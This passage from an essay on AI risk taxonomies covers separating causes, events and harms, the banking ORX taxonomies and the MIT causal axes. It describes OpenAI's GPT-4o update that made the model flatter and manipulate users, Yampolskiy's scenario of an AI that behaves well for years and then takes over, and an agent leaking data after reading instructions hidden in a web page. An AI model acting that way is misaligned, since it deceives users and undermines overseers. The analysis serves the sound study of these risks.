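Only the label differed, so it explains the change. The algorithm's manufacturer confirmed the problem on its own data from 3.7 million patients, in which Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Using a label that combined health with cost cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

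The paper's abstract reports a larger rise in the share of Black patients receiving extra help, from 17.7% to 46.5%. That figure comes from a simulation in which the researchers replaced healthier white patients with sicker Black patients until the gap closed. It measures the size of the problem, while the retrained algorithms show how much changing the label would achieve. All these results come from past records, so they show who the algorithm would have selected, but not whether anyone's health would have improved.

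"Trained to predict cost instead of need" is a better category than "biased data". It identifies one stage, the developers' choice of what to predict, without mentioning the harm. It also points to the right remedy, which is to change what the algorithm predicts. Someone who read only "biased data" might have tried to remove race from the inputs, but the algorithm already excluded it. Adding more Black patients to the data would not have changed what the algorithm predicted.

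Even this category isn't fully uniform, because "change the label" could mean switching to avoidable cost or to chronic conditions, and the second had a larger effect. A precise entry would name the new label. The study also doesn't show how often algorithms that predict cost do no harm, as they might where spending matches need equally well in every group. The manufacturer's check shows only that the problem wasn't confined to one hospital.

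### Whether categories are only conventions

Bowker and Star hold that every category favours somebody's point of view. One could object more radically that if categories are conventions, no set of them can be more correct than another. Eberhardt (2016), in *Green and grue causal variables*, builds on a mathematical result by Spirtes that supports this objection. Two different sets of variables can describe the same causal system equally well, which suggests that no set is uniquely correct.

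In a version of one of Spirtes's examples, the flats have one lamp at the front door and another above the icy step. The caretaker could record whether each lamp is on, or whether the door lamp is on and whether the two lamps match. You can work out either record from the other, so they contain the same information.

But suppose the caretaker records only whether the lamps match. Tonight the door lamp is on, the step lamp is off, and someone orders the caretaker to make them match. Turning on the step lamp would carry out the order and show tenants the ice. Turning off the door lamp would also carry it out, but would leave tenants in the dark. So although the two full descriptions were equivalent, "the lamps match" is useless as a cause on its own. A taxonomy always leaves something out, so its builder can't rely on complete descriptions being equivalent.

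A bad choice of categories can also produce false claims. *Variable Definition and Independent Components*, by Casini, Moneta and Capasso, considers methods that infer causal arrows from correlations. For example, HDL might cause one disease and LDL another, while the data contain only total cholesterol and the two diseases. The diseases are unrelated in the whole population, but among people with the same total cholesterol, those without the first disease are more likely to have the second. A standard method infers from this pattern that the diseases cause the cholesterol, which is backwards. Recording HDL and LDL separately avoids the mistake.

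People can choose their categories, much as they can choose between miles and kilometres, but they can't choose the consequences of merging things that have different effects. The right choice also depends on the purpose of the analysis. Casini and colleagues find that the same variable can be well defined alongside some variables and badly defined alongside others. For example, total cholesterol is a suitable variable for studying how dairy products affect it.

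The available data often limit the choice of categories too. *A model based approach to the problem of variable choice* argues that scientists can justify their variables by the measurements and techniques available to them. Many AI incident reports don't say whether a biased system's data had wrong labels or left out some groups, so a taxonomy builder who has only those reports may have to keep "biased data" as a class. The class can still be used to count incidents, as long as anyone who asks what fixing the data would prevent is told that the reports can't show this.

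## Separating sources, mechanisms, events and harms into facets

An incident report may give the cause only as "biased data", but it usually also describes what the system did and who was harmed. If a taxonomy allows only one class per incident, a coder who picks "biased data" cannot record the rest. In a faceted classification, the coder answers a separate question about each stage of the causal chain, and can enter "unknown" for one stage and still record the others.

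The Indian mathematician and librarian S. R. Ranganathan introduced this method for classifying books in his *Colon Classification* (1933). Earlier schemes were mostly long lists of ready-made subjects, so a librarian with a book on treating tuberculosis of the lungs by X-ray in India had to find the closest subject on the list. In Ranganathan's scheme, the librarian describes the book under separate aspects, or facets (organ, disease, treatment, place), and joins the symbols for each with punctuation marks, including the colon that gave the scheme its name. Ranganathan thought that five very general facets were enough for any subject: personality (roughly, the main thing the book is about), matter, energy, space and time. The procedure is the same for AI risks, but the facets need to be different.

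Facets reduce the number of definitions a taxonomy's builder has to write. Suppose a taxonomy has five facets (source, mechanism, event, harm and the group harmed) with five values each. The builder writes 25 definitions, which give 5⁵ = 3,125 combinations. A single list with the same detail would need an entry for each combination. A sixth kind of source would take one more definition and add 625 combinations.

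Facets also prevent some double counting. A leak that a company might otherwise file under both "privacy" and "cyberattack" gets a single record, with an attack as the source and loss of privacy as the harm.

Many combinations of facet values will never occur. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues classify computer faults from eight viewpoints, such as whether a fault lies in hardware or software and whether a human or nature produced it. Each viewpoint has two values, which gives 256 possible combinations, but the team found only 31 that were likely. Questions about human motives, for instance, don't apply to a fault caused by a cosmic ray. A form therefore needs separate options for "not applicable" and "unknown", because a blank could mean either.

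The combinations also spread the data thinly. A database of 1,000 incidents would fill less than a third of 3,125 cells even if each one fell in a different cell. Analysts will usually have to compare two facets at a time, which gives 25 cells with an average of 40 incidents in each.

### What banks did

Banks ran into the problem of mixed lists before AI researchers did. They use "operational risk" for losses from things like fraud, mistakes and computer failures, rather than bad loans or falling markets. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, had supplied a list of event types, but firms moved away from it as newer risks such as cyberattacks grew. ORX, an association through which financial firms share loss data, collected the lists that 60 firms were using. Its *Event Type Operational Risk Taxonomy* (2019) reports that these lists often included causes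 or failed controls among the risks.

ORX first built a taxonomy of events alone. In *An emergent taxonomy for operational risk*, Carrivick, Bishop and colleagues combined 58 of the firms' lists and kept two back to check the result, which has 16 broad risks and 61 narrower ones. The lists alone didn't always yield classes without overlap, so the team sometimes narrowed the scope and separated risks with the help of industry experts.

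A year later, ORX's *Cause and Impact Operational Risk Reference Taxonomy* (2020) provided separate lists of causes and impacts, drawing on data from 50 firms. Most firms already sorted causes into people, processes, systems and external factors. Many also recorded non-financial impacts, and their categories covered both how an event affects the firm, for example through its reputation, and which people it affects, such as customers. These are two separate facets, which is why the five-facet example above lists the harm separately from the group harmed.

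A "bow-tie" diagram joins the three lists, with causes on the left, the event in the middle and impacts on the right. Suppose a supplier's faulty update stops a bank's payments for a day. The update is the cause, the outage is the event, and compensation and angry customers are the impacts. If a different supplier's mistake exposes customer records, the event and impacts change but the cause is in the same class, so the bank can see that it has a problem with suppliers.

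Some risks still cut across the lists. ORX's *The power of a common language* describes the first round of loss data that banks and insurers submitted under the new taxonomy. Third-party risks often became visible only when firms used the narrower event classes and added a "theme" flag. The flag works as another facet, which ORX could add without rebuilding the event list.

The banks' experience shows that an industry can agree on facets and use them, but not that facets reduce losses. ORX cites a survey in which members found that the taxonomy saved them time and money in setting up their own, but ORX sells the full guidance, so it has an interest in a favorable result. Facets also don't correct for selection on the outcome. A collection of losses still omits days when a supplier's update went wrong but the payments went through.

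### AI schemes that separate the stages

Gipiškis and colleagues drew up their taxonomy partly because the MIT repository's domains mix causes with effects. Theirs has a list of harms and, apart from it, five "dimensions" for risk sources:

- whether somebody acted intentionally, unintentionally or partly intentionally
- whether a human, an AI or both together triggered the risk
- whether the failure was isolated or arose from the system as a whole
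- whether the problem was what the AI could do or what it failed to do
- whether the risk emerged before or after deployment

Without finer subdivisions, the dimensions have 12 values and 72 combinations. They are meant to help identify remedies, and several of the values do. For example, a company can respond to intentional misuse with usage policies and customer identity checks, while an AI that triggers harm by itself needs more human oversight.

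The harm list compiled by Gipiškis and colleagues is supposed to cover only harms, not the factors that lead to them, but several entries break this rule. Autonomous weapons are on the list, though they hurt nobody while in storage. Deception is a way of getting people to do or believe something, and the harm is what they lose by it, such as their savings. A cyberattack can fail and cause no harm. Part of the problem is the definition of harm, which includes any "negative event" that entails damage or loss and so merges the event with its result. The list's origins may also contribute. Most of it comes from two earlier documents, one of which drew on company policies, and such policies tend to forbid activities. Classifying the weapons as a source and the attack or deception as an event would fix these entries, leaving deaths, injuries and lost money as the harms.

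One of the source dimensions has the opposite problem. It classes a failure as "isolated" if the harm is consistent with the underlying fault, and as a "system" failure if it isn't, or if the harm comes from several components interacting. Nobody can judge consistency until the harm has happened. The interaction criterion works better. In Gipiškis and colleagues' example, the Flash Crash of 2010, trading programs that each worked as intended contributed to a brief stock market collapse by reacting to one another. An engineer could have seen beforehand that the programs would interact.

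Galdon Clavell and colleagues distinguish risks, which they define as abstract harms, from mechanisms and causes. The separation works well in their main example, the leaking of personal data. In the mechanism they call disclosure, someone enters an email address into the model's context and the model later reveals it to another person. In memorisation, the model repeats an address from its training text. These are different processes and need different tests. The team also calls accessibility barriers a mechanism, although they are not a process.

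For disclosure, the team used published results for GPT-4-0314, an early version of GPT-4. The model revealed the address in 0% of trials when the prompt contained no example of a leak, 51% with one example and 84% with three. Memorisation has stricter thresholds, with the worst severity score starting at a rate of 30%, compared with 60% for disclosure, because people who type in an address have some idea that they are exposing it, while people whose data is in the training text may have no idea. An auditor with a single class for "privacy leaks" would have to choose one threshold for both.

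The top level of the taxonomy separates causes from effects less clearly. One of its ten risk categories is "Governance", which covers problems such as missing accountability and poor documentation. Galdon Clavell and colleagues explain why governance matters by arguing that systems discriminate because no process required a fairness check before deployment. By that account, poor governance is a cause of discrimination, yet the taxonomy lists both as risks at the same level. A lack of "Transparency and Explainability", another category, is likewise a condition that makes harm harder to notice or contest. Even the passage that distinguishes causes from mechanisms is inconsistent, since it gives unrepresentative training data as an example of a cause and "dataset bias" as an example of a mechanism.

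This is because Eticas separates subcategories wherever an auditor would need a different test method, and reviewing a company's paperwork takes a different method from measuring a model's outputs. The resulting taxonomy is useful for planning an audit but less useful for tracing a harm back to its origin, because the entries have a field for mechanisms and none for causes. Eticas also publishes the mechanisms for only a few worked examples, so outsiders can't check whether the other mechanisms are processes or types of harm.

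Golpayegani and colleagues also link the stages. They built two ontologies, which are machine-readable vocabularies that specify how terms relate to each other. AIRO contains the general terms, and VAIR adds 402 more specific classes. A risk source can create a risk, the risk's direct outcome is a consequence, and the consequence's effect on people, society or the environment is an impact. The team added impacts because ISO's standards address a risk's effect on an organisation's objectives, whereas the EU AI Act protects people's health, safety and rights.

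Uber's face recognition check failed to identify some drivers, particularly those from ethnic minorities, and drivers it failed to recognise twice in a row lost their contract and licence. With a separate entry for impact, a company has to record the lost livelihood as well as the accuracy problem. AIRO lets users attach a control at any of the stages, so the company could record both better face recognition and human review before each dismissal as remedies.

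AIRO's main chain has no separate place for the event, though. ISO defines a consequence as the outcome of an event, and Golpayegani and colleagues replaced "event" with "risk", which they define as a state of uncertainty. A state of uncertainty doesn't happen at half past nine on a Tuesday, as a failed identity check does. The vocabulary is also lopsided. VAIR has 44 kinds of risk source but only four consequences and five impacts, so it can distinguish causes much more finely than harms. (The team doesn't claim that it is complete.)

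A program that scans ontologies for common errors found that some of the classes aren't "disjoint", meaning that a user can put the same item into two of them. Golpayegani and colleagues left this unchanged because some classes can share members. Allowing this overlap is reasonable, even though it looks like the mixing that separate stages should prevent.

### Why the same thing can be a cause and an effect

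AIRO and VAIR later contributed to a larger vocabulary from the DPVCG, a community group of the web standards body W3C. The vocabulary's documentation uses human error to show that the same concept can fill different roles. Human error is a risk source when a developer introduces a bug, the risk itself when a badly designed screen leads a user to delete important data, and a consequence when a developer recovering from a data breach restores the wrong backup. The group therefore labels its terms "potential risk source", "potential consequence" and so on, and lets whoever assesses the case choose the role.

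The 2004 paper on computer faults explains where these shifting roles come from. Avižienis and colleagues divide a breakdown into three parts. A **failure** is the event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An **error** is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure, and a **fault** is the judged or supposed cause of the error. A fault can lie dormant for years without producing an error, and many errors never become failures, because a backup catches them or the system never uses the faulty data. But when a component does fail, its failure is a fault for the system that contains it and for any other system that relies on it:

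fault → error → failure → fault → error → failure → …

VioGén, one of the cases that Golpayegani and colleagues model, illustrates a causal chain that includes people. Spanish police use VioGén to estimate how likely a victim of domestic violence is to be assaulted again by the same person. Victims answer a questionnaire, a statistical model turns the answers into a score, and the score influences who gets protection. Some questions were ambiguous, which could make the score too low. Officers could raise it, but in most cases they trusted the system despite warning signs.

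Suppose that an ambiguous question produces a low score, the victim gets no protection, and the attacker returns. The role of each step depends on the **system boundary**, the line between the system under study and everything it interacts with:

| Step | Boundary around the software and questionnaire | Boundary around the officers | Boundary around both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous question | Source | Outside, further back | Source |
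| Score that is too low | Event | Source | Part of the mechanism |
| No police protection | Later effect | Event | Event |
| Another assault | Harm | Harm | Harm |

All of the columns are valid. A software team needs the first, a police trainer needs the second, and the ministry that runs the whole service needs the third. But it would be a mistake to code some cases by the first column and others by the second, and then count how often "low score" was a source.

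The chain also has no natural beginning. An analyst can ask why the question was ambiguous, why nobody tested it, and why the budget didn't cover tests. Avižienis, Laprie and Randell address this in *Fundamental Concepts of Dependability* by treating "fault" as a concept that "serves to stop recursion". Where to stop depends on who is asking. A repair shop can stop at a broken chip and replace it, but a semiconductor physicist wants to know why it broke.

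A taxonomy needs a rule for stopping, or each coder will choose a different place. The rule below combines the system boundary with the idea that a cause is something an intervention could change:

1. Draw the boundary around everything that the taxonomy's intended user could change, or could order somebody else to change.
2. Record as the event the first output or action that crosses the boundary on the way to the harm.
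3. Trace the causes back from the event, and record as sources the earliest factors inside the boundary that somebody could have changed. If something came in from outside, such as an attacker's message, record it too and mark it as external.
4. Record what happened between the sources and the event as the mechanism, and the resulting damage or loss outside the boundary as the harm.
5. Keep the same boundary for every case. Anyone who needs a different one should make a second record, in which the event from the first can appear as a source.

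The event in step 2 needn't be a malfunction. A model that writes a persuasive scam email on request hasn't failed in Avižienis and colleagues' sense unless its purpose rules out such requests. The email still crosses the boundary and leads to the harm.

Under step 1, the boundary includes whatever the taxonomy's user could change, whether or not that user accepts the blame. A company that makes a scoring tool might try to shrink its responsibilities by drawing the boundary around its software and leaving out the officers' misplaced trust in the score. But the company could change how the screen presents the score, or ask officers to give a reason for accepting it, so that part of the officers' work falls inside the boundary. Causes that no single user can change, such as competition between companies, stay outside a developer's boundary and belong in a regulator's record.

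### One case through every facet

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and it became sycophantic, flattering users, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April and had noticed the problem by Sunday. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) covers the training, the tests and the decision to release, so it provides information for nearly every facet.

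In the late stages of training, the model writes answers, several "reward signals" rate them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The update added a signal from ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Among other changes, it also altered the model's memory of past conversations and added fresher data. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' ratings probably made the sycophancy worse because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

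For a developer's taxonomy, the boundary runs around OpenAI's training, testing and release, and ends at the user's screen:

| Facet | Entry | How firm the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Source | A new reward signal from users' ratings, combined with other changes to training | OpenAI's early assessment |
| Source | No test for sycophancy before release | OpenAI states it as fact |
| Source | A decision to release although some expert testers found the model's behaviour slightly off | OpenAI states it as fact |
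| Mechanism | Training favoured agreeable answers as the main reward signal lost influence | OpenAI's belief |
| Event | ChatGPT gave sycophantic answers to users | OpenAI states it as fact |
| Harm | Possible damage to mental health, emotional over-reliance or risky behaviour | OpenAI raises it as a concern and reports no cases |
| Group harmed | ChatGPT users, if anyone | Follows from the entry above |

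The form needs room for three sources because they contributed in different ways. The changes to training made the model sycophantic, and the missing test and the release decision let it reach the public. A sycophancy test would not have changed the model, but it might have prevented its release. The classification also depends on the boundary. The finished sycophantic model would be the event for a team responsible only for training, but a source for a team responsible only for release.

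OpenAI's categories help to explain the missing test. The safety evaluations that could block a release mostly concerned harm by malicious users, but sycophancy can arise without them. The company was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but hadn't yet made this research part of its release process. It has since promised to treat problems of behaviour and personality as reasons to stop a launch.

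Entries should also record what the company knew and did, without judging it by the result. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (29 April 2025), OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". "Too much" is a judgement from the result, so nobody could have used that class before the model misbehaved. "Added a reward signal from users' ratings" describes something an engineer can look for in any model, including those that turned out well. OpenAI also calls the release decision "the wrong call", but the people who made it had good scores from the standard tests and from a trial with a small number of users. Avižienis and colleagues class such decisions as deliberate faults without malice, and observe that people often recognise these faults only after the system has behaved unacceptably.

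The first explanation, on 29 April, also gave a simpler cause than the second, on 2 May. A coder who filled in the form after the first would probably have entered one source and had to revise the entry after the second. Recording the strength of the evidence next to each entry makes such revisions easier and keeps a database from presenting a company's suspicion as fact.

Facets can't show which of the changes to training mattered. Restoring the old version was an intervention, but it reversed all the changes at once, so it can show at most that together they made the model more sycophantic. To separate the effects of three changes, OpenAI would have to train and compare eight versions, one for each combination, and the update contained more than three changes. Comparing the update with earlier ones would take less work. OpenAI had released five major updates in about a year, but it hasn't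 published which reward signals each one used.

The harm entry is the weakest. OpenAI mentions possible damage to mental health, but the account doesn't describe anyone who suffered it. A taxonomy that sorts by harm would have to put the case under a harm that nobody has established, or leave it out. A taxonomy with facets can include the case and mark the harm "not established". An analyst shouldn't then count the case as harmless, because a company that looks at ratings and usage for a few days is unlikely to find out whether a user followed bad advice.

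## Choosing mutually exclusive axes

The record of OpenAI's sycophantic model has three entries under "source", so in a database of such records, source entries would outnumber incidents. A designer who wants to count each case once can turn a facet into an axis, whose values are mutually exclusive and exhaustive, so that every case has exactly one value.

When coders must give each incident exactly one value on an axis, the shares of the values add up to 100%, which makes them easy to chart and compare. If the share of incidents that begin before deployment rises from 10% to 15%, the combined share of all the others must have fallen by five points. Having only one answer from each coder also makes it simpler to check whether two coders agree.

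The drawback of mutually exclusive values is that coders have to pick one even when two apply, or fall back on a leftover value such as "other". This isn't a problem for the year of an incident, but causes are harder because most harms have several. *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) describes someone who slips on an icy path and breaks a hip. Besides the ice, the causes might include an old head injury that affected the person's balance, the wrong shoes, a strong wind and the lack of a handrail.

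### From eight cells to three axes

The MIT Causal Taxonomy, the companion to the MIT list of risk domains, shows what exclusive axes can and can't do with causes. Slattery and colleagues developed it from Yampolskiy's grid, which they chose because it was simple, comprehensive, clearly defined and widely cited. The grid has eight cells, and Yampolskiy gives examples for each:

| | On purpose | By mistake | Environment | Independently |
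|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before deployment | Someone builds an AI to commit crimes | Designers give an AI goals that conflict with human values | An AI arrives ready-made, for example in a signal from space | A self-improving AI develops goals of its own |
| After deployment | Activists help an unsafe AI escape from a laboratory | An AI misunderstands a spoken command | A hardware defect flips a bit | A self-improving AI behaves well for years, then takes over |

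The first three columns cover causes outside the system, and the last covers changes the system makes to itself. But the columns overlap. Yampolskiy considers deliberately malevolent AI the most dangerous kind partly because its makers can build in every other kind of fault. The last column also includes IBM's Watson, which picked up swearing from bad data, although bad data comes from outside the system. The rows can also be hard to separate, because an AI that keeps rewriting itself has no clear moment of deployment. For such systems, Yampolskiy suggests comparing the periods before and after they reach advanced capabilities.

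Slattery and colleagues first split the grid's causes into two axes, one for whether the cause was inside or outside the AI and one for whether it was intentional. This allowed combinations that the grid lacked, such as an AI that does harm on purpose. The grid had no separate cell for that case because they had interpreted "independently" as internal and unintentional. Such cases make up about 8% of the risks they eventually coded.

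Trial coding led to more changes. "Cause" was too broad a name for an axis because it seemed to include intent and timing, so the team changed it to "actor". An outside expert objected that people use guns to kill people, but guns aren't actors, so the team changed "actor" to "entity". Each axis also originally had separate values for "both" and "unclear", which the team merged into "other" because most of the clearly described risks fitted one of the two main values.

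| Axis | Main values | When coders use "other" |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | A decision or action by a human, or by an AI system, causes the risk | The risk comes from humans and AI interacting, or the entity is ambiguous or unspecified |
| Intent | The risk is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal (intentional), or an unexpected one (unintentional) | The document doesn't make the intent clear |
| Timing | The risk occurs before deployment, or after it | The risk occurs in both phases, or the document gives no clear time |

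The team coded 1,480 of the repository's 1,725 risks, or 86%. It excluded 136 that came with too little information, 87 that didn't meet its definition of a risk, and 22 for other reasons, such as a description as broad as "damage to political and economic institutions". One person coded each risk, and the team hasn't tested whether outsiders would choose the same values.

### What the percentages count

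The AI Incident Database has applied the same axes to 988 real incidents. Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, explains that a language model read the reports and chose the values. The two sets of results are very different:

| Axis | Value | Risks in the literature | Reported incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | AI | 42% | 71% |
| | Human | 38% | 28% |
| | Other | 21% | 1% |
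| Intent | Intentional | 35% | 42% |
| | Unintentional | 35% | 57% |
| | Other | 30% | 1% |
| Timing | Before deployment | 13% | 2% |
| | After deployment | 62% | 97% |
| | Other | 25% | 1% |

(The first three figures for the literature add up to 101% because of rounding.)

The 42% in the literature column is the share of entries whose source document attributed the risk to an AI system, not the share of AI risks that AI systems cause. Slattery and colleagues coded each risk as its source presented it and deliberately avoided adding their own interpretation. If a paper warns that chatbots spread falsehoods, the entry counts towards "AI", even if the underlying problem is that a company released the chatbot too early.

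Mutually exclusive values ensure that each entry counts once on each axis, but a risk with several entries still counts more than once. A risk that appears in 30 documents can count 30 times, and an author who divides a topic into ten subcategories influences the totals more than one who uses two. The entries also count equally, whether the risk is likely or far-fetched.

The incident column doesn't measure causes either. Journalists mostly write about systems that people already use, which probably explains why so few incidents date from before deployment. The shares also change with the news. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Incident timeline* shows that the proportions attributed to humans and to intentional acts rose every year from 2021 to 2025. Over roughly the same period, incidents involving AI-generated video, voices and images grew to about half of the total. Much of the change may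 therefore reflect more deepfakes rather than humans becoming more dangerous relative to AI.

An axis is of little use for comparing incidents if nearly all of them have the same value. Guessing "after deployment" for every case in the AI Incident Database would be right 97% of the time. *RiskNet* also uses the three axes. Its program got the timing right in 94% of test incidents but scored only 0.34 out of 1 on F1, a measure that can expose poor performance on rare values.

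### What ends up in "other"

Suppose a fraudster asks a chatbot for a convincing letter from a bank, the chatbot writes it, and a pensioner sends the fraudster money. The harm depended on both the fraudster's actions and the chatbot's. On the entity axis, the coder can choose "human", "AI" or "other", but can acknowledge that both contributed only by choosing "other".

But "other" also covers documents too vague to identify any entity, so nobody can tell from the 21% how many risks involve interaction. About 8% of all coded risks are "other" on all three axes, which suggests that their descriptions are vague, though some could be interactions that span both phases. The repository's public page, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, defines "other" even more vaguely, as "some other reason or ambiguous", and doesn't mention interaction.

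Classifying incidents by entity can easily hide the interaction between people and AI. Only eight of the 988 incidents in the data have "other" as their entity, yet 193 belong to a subdomain for fraud, scams and manipulation, which by definition involves people using AI to gain an advantage over others. Almost all of these must therefore be under "human" or "AI". The language model may have tended to choose a definite category, or one party may have looked responsible in the news reports.

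Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme simplifies. They write that many risks come from humans and AI interacting, and that developers now retrain and update models continuously, which blurs the line between before and after deployment. They add that the documents they reviewed rarely discussed interaction explicitly. This is a fair defence of a scheme meant to describe the literature, because a coder can't record an interaction that the author didn't mention. But it doesn't justify putting the interactions that authors did mention in the same category as cases where the authors were unclear.

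### Where and when, but not how

Entity, intent and timing help to narrow down a cause, but they don't identify the mechanism. The second most common combination in the literature, at 14% of coded risks, is an AI unintentionally causing harm after deployment. This could include a chatbot that invents a court case, a car that fails to detect a pedestrian and a model that reveals an address from its training data. No single change would prevent all three, so the combination fails the check that each class should correspond to one change. Yampolskiy's grid had the same gap. It leaves out the technology, according to *Reporting on Decision-Making Algorithms and some Related Ethical Questions* (2019).

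The gap matters when somebody uses the shares to make policy. Slattery and colleagues call their scheme descriptive, yet they also suggest that regulators could address the human share of risks through training requirements and the AI share through technical standards. But by their own figures, about three-fifths of the risks attributed to humans are intentional, and training won't stop a fraudster who clones voices. A technical standard that made cloning harder might, even though the scheme attributes the risk to humans.

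"Intentional" is a mixed class too, because it covers any expected outcome of pursuing a goal. The fraudster expects and wants the victim to lose money. A company that automates its call centre expects the staff to lose their jobs but may regret it. The police can pursue the fraudster, but the company's staff may need redundancy pay or retraining.

The values also depend on which cause the coder has in mind. *ASTRA* (Aggarwal, Basotia and colleagues, 2026), a risk framework for India, considers a user who makes a malicious deepfake. It traces the harm to a design flaw, the lack of strong guardrails, because it counts a risk as a safety risk if a new version of the AI could reduce it. A coder who followed this rule on the MIT axes would probably enter a human (the developer), unintentional, before deployment. One who started from the user would enter a human, intentional, after deployment.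 Both entries describe causes of the same deepfake, but they differ on intent and timing. The instructions for an axis therefore need to specify which action it describes, such as the last human action before the event.

### Shares that add up to more than 100%

Better instructions would make coders more consistent, but they can't divide a harm between causes that only produce it together. Suppose a company tests AI agents with and without two protections, a filter against hidden instructions and a rule that a person must approve each email. It runs 1,000 agents under each combination and counts those that leak data:

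| | No approval | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 11 leaks | 1 leak |
| Filter | 1 leak | 1 leak |

Adding the filter to agents with neither protection prevents ten of their 11 leaks, so the missing filter accounts for 10/11, or 91%, of them. Adding approval instead also prevents ten, so the missing approval accounts for 91% as well. The two shares add up to 182%, although both protections together can prevent at most ten leaks.

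The arithmetic is correct. Ten of the leaks needed both gaps, so each of those leaks counts towards both shares. To see how much double counting there is in general, let R₁₁ be the rate of harm with both factors present, R₁₀ and R₀₁ the rates with only the first or only the second, and R₀₀ the rate with neither:

- Share due to the first factor: (R₁₁ − R₀₁) / R₁₁
- Share due to the second factor: (R₁₁ − R₁₀) / R₁₁
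- Share that removing both would prevent: (R₁₁ − R₀₀) / R₁₁

Adding the first two and subtracting the third gives the excess:

(R₁₁ − R₁₀ − R₀₁ + R₀₀) / R₁₁

For the agents, the excess is (11 − 1 − 1 + 1) / 11, or 91%, which is the difference between 182% and the 91% that the company can prevent. The excess is zero only if the two factors' effects are additive.

If the ten leaks had needed three gaps instead of two, the shares would total 273%. As Rothman and Greenland put it, the sum "has no upper limit". The sum can also be too low. If either gap were enough on its own to cause all 11 leaks, closing just one would prevent none of them, so each would get a share of 0%, although closing both would still prevent 91%.

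Rothman and Greenland describe a dispute in which scientists overlooked that one case can have several causes. In the 1970s, a paper by researchers at the US National Institutes of Health proposed that as much as 40% of cancer was due to exposures at work. Some critics replied that smoking, diet, alcohol and other causes accounted for so much cancer that far less than 40% was left. Whether or not the estimate was right, this objection was wrong, because the same cancer can be due to both smoking and asbestos. Someone could make the same mistake with the MIT figures by arguing that AI and humans account for 80% of risks, so competition between companies can explain at most 20%. But a release rushed because of competition could contribute to any number of the risks under "AI" and "human".

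Which factor looks like the cause can also depend on which factors happen to vary. Some chickens develop yellow legs, but only if they have certain genes and eat yellow corn. Rothman and Greenland imagine one farmer who feeds yellow corn to several breeds, sees yellow legs in only one, and concludes that the cause is genetic. Another farmer keeps only the susceptible breed, feeds some of the birds white corn, and concludes that the cause is diet. Similarly, if none of a company's agents had a filter, an analyst might blame every leak on the lack of approval.

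Policymakers who rely on shares therefore need to know how the causes relate to each other. Woodward (2019), in *Causal Attribution, Counterfactuals and Disease Interventions*, examines this problem in the Global Burden of Disease project, which attributes deaths and illness worldwide to their causes. Woodward argues that such data reliably predict an intervention's effects only under strong independence assumptions, which often don't hold.

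### Recording several causes without giving up the axes

A designer can keep the entity axis mutually exclusive by giving human-AI interaction its own value. The coder would choose one of "human", "AI", "both", "neither" and "not stated", and the shares would again add up to 100%. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* takes a similar approach in epidemiology. It assigns weights to classes of causes that act together, instead of dividing the disease among individual exposures.

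Rothman and Greenland's invented figures for head and neck cancer can illustrate the idea. They assume 12 cases per 100,000 person-years among smokers who drink, four among smokers who don't, three among drinkers who don't smoke, and one among people who do neither. For people who do both, smoking accounts for 75% of cases and alcohol for 67%, which comes to 142%. Counting combinations instead gives:

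| What the case needed | Cases out of 12 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Neither habit | 1 | 8% |
| Smoking but not alcohol | 3 | 25% |
| Alcohol but not smoking | 2 | 17% |
| Both habits | 6 | 50% |

This calculation assumes that neither habit ever prevents cancer, and that there are no cases in which each habit alone would have been enough to cause it. The shares are also more informative than the original pair, because they show that half of the cases would disappear if people gave up either habit.

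If an axis sorts harms by whether a human or an AI caused them, a "both" category can end up containing every case, because people build and train every AI system and so, in a broad sense, every harm has a human cause. (Rothman and Greenland similarly consider disease 100% genetic and 100% environmental.) The designer can avoid this by, for example, classifying only actions after deployment and recording design decisions separately.

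To record what the causes were and how they fit together, which an interaction value doesn't show, coders need to enter several causes per incident and give each a role. A trigger sets off the event. An enabling condition was already in place, and the trigger would have had no effect without it. A failed safeguard was meant to stop the event but didn't. Ezell and colleagues describe a similar distinction in accident analysis, where investigators separate unsafe acts, such as errors of skill, from the preconditions for them.

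Suppose an agent that did require approval leaked a customer's data. The record might look like this:

| Cause | Role | Entity | Intent | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An attacker hid instructions in a web page | Trigger | Human | Intentional | After deployment |
| The developer released the agent without a filter | Enabling condition | Human | Unintentional | Before deployment |
| An employee approved the email without reading it | Failed safeguard | Human | Unintentional | After deployment |

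Each cause has one value on each axis, but the incident has three causes. A coder limited to one line might have entered "AI, unintentional, after deployment" because the agent sent the email. Rothman and Greenland describe the same habit with a light switch, which people think of as the only cause of the light because it acts last, although the light also needs wiring, power and a working bulb.

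"Failed" is a judgement made after the event, so it belongs under the role and not in the description of the cause.

If each incident can have several causes, a report might state that 60% of incidents involved a missing filter and 55% an unread approval. These percentages add up to more than 100%, so they shouldn't appear in a pie chart, but the overlap is useful. *Avoidable Portion of Tobacco-Attributable Acute Care Hospital Days and Its Cost* points out that when a disease has several causes, health authorities have more ways to prevent it. Similarly, a company that can't get its staff to read every email may still be able to install a filter.

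The values of an axis should therefore be mutually exclusive, but coders shouldn't have to choose a single cause for each incident. "What caused the leak?" is a poor question for an axis because it can have several correct answers. "Did the agent have a filter?" and "Did a person read the email before approving it?" work better because each has only one. If each question has its own axis, with "unknown" as a possible value, coders can record both gaps without deciding which was the real cause. An analyst who also has the answers for agents that didn't leak can then compare all four combinations, as in the company's test, and see whether the two gaps tend to cause harm separately or only together.

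## Grouping by clusters of features

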